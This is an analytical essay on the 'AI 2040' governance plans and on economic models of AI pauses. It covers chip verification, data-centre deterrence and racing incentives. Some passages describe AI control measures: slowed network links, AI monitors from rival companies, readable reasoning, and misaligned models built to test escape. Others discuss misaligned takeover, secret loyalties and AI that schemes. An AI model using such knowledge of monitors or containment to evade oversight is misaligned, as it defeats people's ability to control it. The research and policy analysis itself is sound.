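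Nine months later, Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, which recommends Plan A. The two positions are compatible, because someone deciding where to spend their effort has to consider which future is likely, while a government can consider which is best. *AI 2040* keeps the earlier letters for the plans but changes some of the plans themselves. Plan B now centres on sabotaging China's AI programme, and Plan S, the shutdown, is new.

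### Five responses to the same crisis

In the scenario Hamamoto (2026) recounts in *What Is AI 2040?*, by 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. The plans diverge in 2029, when the president has to choose a response.

Under **Plan D**, the president promises light regulation and the companies keep racing, spending as little as 1% of their resources on safety. AI fully automates programming in early 2030 and makes software research five times as fast as today. By late 2030, AI beats the top experts at virtually everything and research runs at least 250 times as fast. Superintelligence follows in early 2031. The rest of the story is close to the race ending of *AI 2027*, to which Larsen and colleagues refer readers. They call this plan "atrocious". They expect the companies to lose control of their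 AI, and if the companies kept control, a chief executive or president would be tempted to become a dictator. Other powers might also start a war once they realised what was about to happen.

In **Plan C**, the leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety. The president spends a year talking to company heads and foreign governments, but the talks fail because China wants to inspect American data centres and the United States refuses. The leading company reluctantly pauses just before full automation. Its competitors catch up, and the companies then persuade the president that they can use 20% of their computing power for safety and still outpace China. A variant called C+ uses domestic regulation to secure a slowdown of at least two months.

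Larsen and colleagues think a few months would be too short for safety teams that are small, rushed and overconfident about their work. But they disagree about the risk of misaligned takeover under Plan C, which Larsen and Kokotajlo put at about 70% and Greenblatt put at about 20%.

In **Plan B**, the United States merges the labour, chips and algorithms of its main AI companies into one project under the president, and sabotages China's programme to gain time. Other countries ask how they can verify what the project is doing and get no satisfactory answer. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing power to AI systems and escalating towards war. A government could also sabotage a rival without slowing its own AI development, which would combine the dangers of a race with those of an early conflict.

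**Plan A** begins when the president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Chinese leaders accept partly because they too worry about job losses and rogue AI, and partly because, according to Astral Codex Ten, China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

**Plan S** is a global moratorium, and MIRI's treaty is a detailed blueprint for it. Governments track most AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs and ban research into better algorithms. People can still use existing models, about twice as much as before, because the chips that used to train new models now run existing ones. By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power. Covert projects start in many places, but computer scientists come to regard AI research much as biologists regard human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

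### How the plans compare

Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated the results of each plan in a supplement, "Comparing Possible Plans". The table gives the figures as Hamamoto reports them. The first three columns show Lifland's median estimates, assuming that people start trying to carry out the plan in early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from the Automated Coder to AI capable of taking over the world. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the six co-authors gave for each plan happening.

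| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: full-speed race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| C: one company spends its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| B: sabotage of China | About 2 years with cyberattacks only, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
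| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| S: shutdown | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "Other" |

All five considered Plan D the most likely. Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, according to Lawfare.

Lifland was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. The numbers are the judgments of people who recommend Plan A, so they aren't independent evidence for it, but they do show that the recommendation depends on how much safety effort helps. Plan C lengthens the takeoff by only about a month compared with Plan D, yet its estimated chance of avoiding takeover is 15 points higher, so Lifland must expect safety effort to matter a great deal, even over a short period. Plan D provides about 200 researcher-years of safety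 work in total, compared with a million under Plan A.

Preventing takeover also doesn't guarantee a great future. Dividing the third column by the second gives the chance of a great future if takeover is avoided, which is about 40% under Plan D and 58% under Plan A. Even the best of these plans therefore leaves a large chance that the future goes badly for some other reason, such as a small group taking permanent control.

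The co-authors' individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A range from 70% to 81%, leaving a risk of 19–30%. This is well above the 7% Greenblatt gave for the earlier Plan A, though the two plans are not identical. For Plan D, their estimates of avoiding takeover range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt). Someone who is more optimistic about a race would expect less benefit from a difficult international agreement.

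The starting date may be the weakest assumption. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues published an even earlier forecast in November. If automation came that soon, a president who began negotiating in 2029 would start after the takeoff had begun. The co-authors have since suggested that domestic regulation might have to come first.

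### Finding the chips

Plan A controls AI by controlling chips, which are much harder to copy or hide than software. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s, worth about $100 million, declare their holdings first. Within a year, governments have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Chip factories and their suppliers also declare their sales, so analysts can compare reported sales with reported purchases.

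About 1% of sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no records or the chips are no longer in use. Satellite images later reveal about half of the missing computing power. To find the rest, both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. By the end of the first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Astral Codex Ten gives a slightly different figure, that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

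Even a hidden 1% of the world's computing power would be 2.8 million H100-equivalents, assuming 2,800 are 0.001%. MIRI's treaty would let an owner leave no more than 16 undeclared. Plan A can tolerate more undeclared computing power because a covert project would have to overtake legal projects that keep advancing, with a small fraction of the chips. Under a halt, it would only have to pass the level at which legal projects had stopped.

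Governments then move the chips they have found to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors can inspect them. Auditors at the factories check that new chips also go to licensed data centres.

### Pausing training without shutting everything down

All new training stops during the first year, but people can still use existing models. To enforce this, each country fits devices in the other's data centres to show that the chips are only running models, not training them. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains some ways to check. Inspectors can repeat a sample of the declared work, as under MIRI's treaty, or the data centre can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it did the declared work but doesn't reveal the data involved.

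Plan A starts with this kind of check and then moves on to verifying permitted training. Lui considers the second task arguably harder, because an inspector must confirm that a run stays within agreed limits, and warns against putting most of the available effort into the easier one. The warning makes particular sense for Plan A because its training pause lasts only about a year and everything after the pause depends on verified training.

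The equipment is not ready, and Astral Codex Ten expected it to take one or two years to develop. In December 2026, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a training pause agreed then would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could run again, so joining an agreement would mean giving up much less.

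*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests another method, which checks whether the electric current that a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared. The check compares the current with a reference, and the paper tests it with complete, incomplete and corrupt references. Testing with flawed references matters for a treaty because the country under inspection may be best placed to tamper with them.

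### Open research and dozens of developers

When training resumes in 2030, the members of the agreement, now called the Consortium, make almost all AI research public but keep people's use of the finished models private. The AI Futures Project calls this policy total research transparency, and *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as the "beating heart" of the plan.

Openness is supposed to prevent several of the catastrophes in earlier scenarios. If outsiders can see how a company trains each model, it will be hard for the company to plant a secret loyalty. Rivals and auditors can warn governments about a dangerous method before anyone uses it widely. Dozens of companies in many countries can also reach the frontier, so no single developer controls the strongest AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, extra competitors usually make a disaster more likely because each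 can gain by cutting safety. Plan A tries to remove that gain with a capability limit that applies to everyone and rises at the same rate in every country.

The Consortium also tries to get progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once others know it. Larger models may also be safer to build, since developers can get good performance from models that reason in readable language, without relying on smaller ones whose reasoning is unreadable.

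Publishing every discovery might discourage companies from searching for new algorithms, since competitors could copy them immediately. Readers who discussed the plan with the AI Futures Project doubted the effect would be strong. A company can still profit from being first, and researchers like to publish, so open companies might attract more of them. Romeo Dean, the co-author who led the work on verification, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

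One reader wrote a short scenario to show how that regulation could fail. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use, but leaves out some details. Academics notice that the AI also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about bias, persuasion and a data centre at sea that harms fish. By the time the regulator contacts India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the method may make AI more inclined to scheme, and the president has to decide whether to risk an international crisis over an ambiguous score. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two in this way. AI assistants might help the regulator, but dangerous changes may still look ordinary when companies introduce them.

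Others questioned whether private companies would survive in such a world. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that a government convinced of the danger would take over the companies, and that politicians competing for votes would find this easier to explain than a treaty. The AI policy commentator Séb Krier worried about the power that governments would gain in the name of transparency. Larsen and colleagues replied that the plan spreads power and does not propose nationalisation. They added that governments already have strong powers over AI companies, and that transparency would make these powers easier to see. Their reply addresses the objection to the plan's design better than the prediction about how politicians would behave.

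### Data centres within a rival's reach

Inspections can reveal cheating, but they can't stop a country from expelling the inspectors and using its chips as it likes. Plan A therefore makes each country's computing power easy for its rival to destroy. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China builds its own in Canada. Each country's chips stop working unless they receive regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If either country breaks the agreement, both can expect to lose their data centres. Larsen and colleagues call this **mutually assured compute destruction**.

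This arrangement resembles deterrence by sabotage but fixes some of its weaknesses. Both sides know where the targets are and have agreed in advance what would justify an attack, and an attack would destroy machines far from either country's cities. But the arrangement has to work very quickly, because the plan allows computing power to grow enormously.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how much that growth would speed up an intelligence explosion if the agreement collapsed. Computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as in 2030, and a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last two weeks. If it broke down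 in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same takeoff would last less than a day. Cheats could also use powerful methods that the Consortium had published but banned.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. If a race would almost certainly end in extinction, a faster one can't be much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented a fast takeoff, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

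The threat of destruction is supposed to prevent such a breakdown. Forethought doubts that it would, for three reasons:

1. **Detection may take too long.** A cheat could have millions of expert-level AIs looking for flaws in the monitoring system. A few days might be enough to finish the takeoff, or to copy the new models somewhere safe.
2. **The attack may fail.** The cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. With more than two powers, a country may have to rely on a rival to destroy a third country's chips.
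3. **The victim may decide not to attack.** If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own.

The third reason is the most serious. The fear of losing everything, which stops countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence, would here stop them from enforcing the agreement. Mutual destruction would also leave China relatively weaker. Under the plan, China holds 20% of the world's computing power and the United States holds 35%, a ratio of about one to two. But each country keeps some chips in storage that its rival cannot threaten, in proportion to their shares before the deal, 8% and 80%. If only those chips survived, the ratio would be one to ten.

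A lasting solution would also require destroying the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the attack without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also create the situation in Critch's story, where two countries have automated retaliation and a malfunction starts a war.

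Forethought leans towards the opposite approach: stop building chips and factories, and allow algorithms to improve slowly. Governments could permit more chips later if they needed to, whereas people would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centres. This is a good argument about hardware, but progress in software is harder to reverse because nobody can withdraw a published algorithm. Better algorithms also help covert projects more than extra data centres in Mongolia do. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion independently proposed a similar plan and thought it could often gain 15 to 30 years.

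### A pause in 2035 and a restart in 2040

In 2035, AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses further increases in capability so that it can use AI researchers to solve alignment before anyone builds something smarter.

Nobody knows at this point whether these systems have the goals their makers intended, so the plan relies on **control**, preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Astral Codex Ten describes the precautions. The data centres' network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices as they leave. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the AI does and report suspicious behaviour to people. Developers keep the systems' reasoning readable by people. Researchers deliberately create misaligned AI under strict supervision to see whether it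 could escape.

These precautions work best if the monitoring AI systems have different flaws from the systems they monitor. Total research transparency may weaken that safeguard, because companies that can see one another's methods will probably copy the best ones, and their systems could then share flaws. The alignment research is also less developed than the rest of the plan. The AI Futures Project's alignment roadmap describes what a responsible company should do under Plan C, which allows much less time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* quotes a disclaimer that the roadmap is "a very rough draft".

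In the scenario, alignment becomes a mature science in 2038, and people begin to trust AI systems in 2039. By 2040 they are confident enough to let AI run institutions and equipment that they could no longer shut down. In Astral Codex Ten's version, aligned AI would control nuclear weapons and refuse an order to use them in a coup, while elected politicians would still decide ordinary policy. Regulators then gradually relax the limits, and careful work towards superintelligence resumes.

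The date is partly a storytelling choice. Scott Alexander writes that if trustworthy AI said it needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give it until 2100. But a long delay before the handover would be dangerous, because the arrangement would still depend on governments continuing to cooperate.

### Growth of 50% a year

The economic projections attracted some of the sharpest criticism. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. AI and robots do about 20% of all work by economic value that year, and about 85% in 2035. The share of people with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Fees on computing power and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend" of $45,000 per American adult in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, adjusted for inflation.

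James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that growth of 50% in one year was realistic, and said even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States. He also asked whether people would accept such a fall in employment. Larsen and colleagues say they are uncertain about the figures, which come from their model, and are confident only that AI will transform the economy. The dividend figures have changed between versions. Astral Codex Ten gave $25,000 for 2033 and $1.6 million for 2035.

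Plan A could still work with slower growth, since its inspections and limits on training do not depend on growth. But the promised wealth helps explain why voters and companies would put up with the agreement for ten years, so smaller dividends would make it harder to sustain. Larger dividends could cause trouble abroad. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, while Americans receive about 37 times as much in 2032 and more than 100 times as much in 2035. Larsen and colleagues call this gap a concession to political reality and do not claim it is fair. Other countries might reasonably ask why they should keep helping to enforce the agreement.

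### Covert projects and sudden breakthroughs

The hidden chips limit how long Plan A can take. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country concealing 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage. *A short summary of AI 2040* argues more generally that a longer pause increases the risk that someone secretly develops superintelligence.

A breakthrough could shorten that decade considerably. One reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If so, controlling large data centres would achieve little, and governments would do better to restrict what researchers can share with one another. A participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress works only at large scale. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan adds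 that sudden improvements have rarely come from using far less computing power than the frontier does, and asks why anyone should expect more of them under Plan A.

One possible reason is that by the mid-2030s the world would have a vast number of AI researchers as good as the best human researchers. The Consortium could forbid them to look for such methods, but past research, done only by humans, is a poor guide to how often they would succeed. Secrecy has drawbacks too, because it would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, and if only the US and Chinese governments knew of an efficient method, each could run it without the other finding out.

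Fear of misalignment does not remove the temptation to cheat. A reader pointed out that two countries that think AI is very dangerous will agree on a lower limit, but each can still gain an advantage by going slightly above it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. They do, but Plan A is meant to work between governments that do not trust each other, so it can't rely on this. The scheme of inspection and destruction therefore has to remove any gain from cheating, and that depends on whether anyone would carry out the threat.

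China would gain from the plan even without cheating. It would nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and could read all the American algorithms. Forethought worries that if the agreement then collapsed, China could win the race and establish a global dictatorship. These gains are also part of the reason China might sign, so changing the terms to protect the American lead would make an agreement less likely.

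### Slow down or stop?

The AI Futures Project accepts that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". It argues for Plan A because agreements break down. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine in 2023 and the last limits expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Lifland estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that an AI agreement would dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years. If the rate of failure stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 60%.

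If an agreement failed after three years, people under Plan A would have spent part of that time using better AI to help with alignment research and political decisions. Under Plan S, they would have gained time but would restart the race with less safety research done. This argument for Plan A requires AI to be useful for alignment well before it becomes dangerous. People who think alignment needs rare insights, which current methods do little to produce, have less reason to accept it. Forethought's calculation also weakens the argument, since a failure under Plan A would release far more computing power than one under Plan S.

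Plan S is simpler than Plan A because regulators would have to enforce only one rule, a ban on training new frontier models. Under Plan A, they would have to decide repeatedly, for years and across dozens of companies, how much capability is safe, and one serious misjudgment could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Larsen and colleagues concede that well-meaning officials without technical expertise would be less likely to ruin Plan S than Plan A.

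A reader proposed a more drastic version of a halt, in which governments would dismantle chip factories, the machines that print advanced chips, and the equipment needed to make those machines. If the agreement then failed, countries might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, during which they could negotiate another one. One of the plan's defenders agreed that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of a covert project with 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, such a project would be far behind the most advanced legal projects. Under the reader's proposal, it might improve its algorithms for ten years and come close to automating AI research while everyone else was still negotiating.

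The reader replied that chips often fail after about five years and that a hidden project couldn't replace them. Even a successful project would need factories, robots or weapons to overpower anyone, and other countries would notice those in a world that had given them up. Under Plan A, the robots and data centres would already exist, and a covert AI would only need to seize some of them. The defender was unsure who was right.

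The plans have also received unequal scrutiny. Kokotajlo said that the sketches of Plans B and S are much less detailed than the main scenario, and Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in comparable depth. Critics can therefore challenge Plan A on specifics, such as who would bomb the data centres in Mongolia, while equally awkward questions about how a shutdown would survive several changes of government remain mostly unexplored.

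## Models of pausing alone and pausing together

A leader that pauses alone gains time for safety research but may lose its lead. If rivals pause together, each must worry that the other will cheat. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled both problems in several papers in October and November 2026. Most of the inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project or Gan's own assumptions, so the results are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how likely a catastrophe is.

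### Capability, safety knowledge and two kinds of danger

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one developer's progress from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. The developer doubles its computing power every six months and divides it among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. Better AI speeds up research, so at full speed the developer needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and three for the second half.

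Danger comes from two sources. **State hazard** is the danger of having a capable system in use, and it builds up with every month the system exists. **Step hazard** is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability rises. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

**hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).**

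A developer that slows down therefore spends more months at each level of capability, which adds state hazard, but it reaches each level with more safety knowledge.

At full speed, the hazards over the whole takeoff add up to 1.386, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75). In a second case, the developer first spends 12 months at the starting level while ordinary safety research continues, then follows its original path. The knowledge it gains multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, reducing it to 0.493. The wait adds only 0.018, because the first system is not very dangerous. The total is 0.511, or a 40% chance of catastrophe.

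The 40% and the 75% are both inputs. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce the 40%, using a figure the AI Futures Project had guessed for a different policy. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If it didn't reduce the danger at all, slowing down would only prolong exposure to it, and even companies acting together would have no reason to slow down.

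The uncertainty matters most to a regulator that promises to limit both danger and delay. In Gan's example, the hazard may not exceed about 0.05 a month, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. Without safety research, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so the developer has to halve it almost six times. Even if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the limit takes about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, but if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

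One policy keeps both if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The developer spends a year only on safety research and then follows its original development path. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At 69% of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service for two and a half years, which few companies would accept. At the full productivity Gan assumes, a less disruptive version needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research, and customers lose about 4% of the value of five years' service.

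### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In a companion paper, Gan adds a second country that starts six months behind. This country advances through its own research and through **diffusion**, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

Let u be the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, and its own research continues at a constant speed,

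**catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.**

If 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, u is 4 and the ratio is 5 × 1.61 ÷ 4, or about 2. A leader that is six months ahead can stop for about 12 months before the follower catches up. A follower that copied nothing would need only six months, because its progress would not slow as it caught up. In the full model, where research also accelerates, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion and the catch-up time is again 12 months.

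In the earlier distillation example, copying shortened the catch-up time, but the example assumed that the follower would keep moving at twice the leader's old speed until it caught up. Gan's assumption seems more realistic for ideas that spread gradually, because the last part of a gap may be the hardest to copy. Gan's assumption doesn't cover the theft of a model's weights, which could close the gap almost at once.

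Gan calculated the 81% diffusion share from the AI Futures Project's six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time, so it is also not evidence for that catch-up time. With the same catch-up time and constant research speed, a four-month lead would imply that 94% of the follower's progress came from diffusion, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead as long as its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own. In the example, this takes only about 0.9% of the leader's computing power, compared with the 50% it uses at full speed. If the leader uses only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

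### One country pauses, or both do

The table shows the chance of catastrophe under different policies. The follower races in every case except the mutual pause.

| Policy | If the first country to finish ends all danger | If the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 79% |
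| Leader puts 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older AI models for research | 87% | 97% |

If the first country to finish ends all danger, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 27%, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly because it can last longer. A leader acting alone has to restart after 12 months or lose its lead, but two countries pausing together could continue for 24 or 36 months, and a 36-month pause would lower the risk to 2.3%.

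The leader can also lengthen its pause by protecting its research. Halving diffusion lets it stop for about 15 months instead of 12, and the risk falls from 29% to 18%. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, lengthens the pause to 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24%.

The last two policies in the table make the world more dangerous in the first column, even though they make the leader's own AI safer. Without a rival, the risk ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff, when systems are most dangerous, and the racing follower catches up then. The chance that the follower's AI causes the catastrophe rises from 13% to 47%. An early pause avoids this, because both countries' systems are still fairly weak while the leader waits.

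The main results assume that the danger from both countries' AI ends when the first country finishes, and much depends on this assumption. Gan suggests a defensive intervention as one way the first country could end the danger. A country able to neutralise a rival's AI programme would be close to having a decisive strategic advantage, which is what its rivals fear.

The second column drops that assumption, so the follower continues to the end of its own takeoff. Gan also assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's rate, which makes its AI very dangerous. A 24-month mutual pause then leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 6.7%. The risk ceiling no longer backfires, but only because the risk is already about 99%.

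If the danger continues, the follower's safety research becomes especially important. With the leader pausing alone for 12 months, the risk falls from 94% to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 47% if the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A leader that shares safety methods with the follower therefore protects itself too, provided the methods do not help the follower build more capable AI.

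### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

During a mutual pause in Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps growing, so a secret project that starts later has more chips. A follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would therefore be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

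Gan uses a game to calculate when the agreement stops being worthwhile. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. With a 32% chance of discovery, cheating is worth

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5,

which is the same as complying. Deterrence therefore doesn't need near-certain detection, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

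As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32%, and faster inspection costs more. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than that for monitoring. At the costs Gan assumes, monitoring becomes too expensive when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Changing one input at a time gives very different dates:

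| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart after discovering cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
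| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matching safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Equal computing power hurts because it could let a follower six months behind catch up in 4.4 months through its own research.

The catch-up time would not shrink if computing power stayed constant during the pause. This supports MIRI's proposed cap on chip production and Forethought's suggestion to stop building chips. Plan A's pause fits the model less well, since it would last five years while computing power kept growing. However, the countries in Gan's model can respond to cheating only by racing again, whereas Plan A adds a threat to destroy the cheater's data centres.

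The exact month deserves little weight because it depends on the assumed chances of catastrophe. For the game, Gan assumed a 10% chance if both countries comply and 40% if both race, but the takeoff model gives 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause and 80% for a race. With the takeoff model's figures, the leader would at first rather let a cheat get ahead than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The agreement could hold only from month 6.1, when safety research had made a race less deadly, to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the agreement would fail almost immediately at the same monitoring cost, because the countries would gain too little from it.

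The game also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive success. In the takeoff model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first. Cheating is therefore as tempting as Gan assumes only if a temporary lead can bring a country lasting gains.

### Companies that slow down together

Companies in the same country face a similar problem. Gan applies the takeoff model to three such companies, assuming that a catastrophe caused by one would ruin them all. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the best pace for the three together, they put 0.06% of their computing power into capability research and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%.

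The racing companies go faster because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, and because finishing early improves its odds of winning the market. Without the reward for finishing early, the risk would be 12%. If each company counted all the danger it creates but still competed for the reward, the risk would be 33%. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the reward high enough to make them do so rather than measuring it.

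One cautious company lowers the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

A 69-month takeoff would also be too slow if a foreign rival kept racing, because in the two-country model the follower would overtake after about 14 months. If the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk from the three companies is 47%, so most of the benefit of domestic coordination depends on restraint abroad. The benefit is also smaller if AI is less dangerous to begin with. When the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

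In Gan's model, companies would slow to the coordinated pace without a common rule if they all published their capability research immediately. None could get ahead by moving faster, and each would take account of all the danger its research created. This is another argument for the research transparency in Plan A, but real companies would publish late or keep some discoveries private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

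In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a company can choose to pause alone without a rule requiring it. In the model's cautious outcome, a company that is behind always races. The leader moves a chosen distance beyond what safety knowledge supports, then stops until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The leader is willing to wait because both companies stop once they are level, unless they are already too far ahead of safety knowledge. But when the danger is low enough, racing remains a stable outcome even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI can.

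### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Gan's game starts from a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it should depends partly on how the dangers combine. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) compares several versions of a two-player game. If each side's attempt at recursive self-improvement adds its own danger, a moderate risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a high risk makes restraint better whatever the other side does. If a second attempt adds no danger, the same high risk produces a stag hunt, because restraint doesn't reduce the danger once the other side has gone ahead.

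Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control has to be before a selfish country prefers to pause. Two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it does, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses takes no such risk. The cost of a catastrophe, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely, so a C of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Four strategic worlds can result:

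- **Preemption:** both countries race, and this is the only stable outcome.
- **Trust:** each prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other does, so either outcome is stable.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, and this is the only stable outcome.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has little other chance.

Subversion requires a gap between the countries. For two equally capable countries, the paper's formulas give these thresholds:

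| Situation | C above which pausing pays if the rival pauses | C above which pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, the countries are in Preemption if C is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is above 8.9. If one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. At higher values of C, the laggard pauses too.

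In the 2013 race model, a disaster was never worse than a rival's complete victory. Allowing it to be worse is reasonable, since extinction would be worse for a country than defeat, and makes it possible for a country to pause out of self-interest. But the formulas cover more than a "moratorium", because when both countries pause, one of them still wins and builds superintelligence with no risk. The result therefore supports a slow, careful race more directly than an indefinite ban, and it assumes that enough caution makes superintelligence safe.

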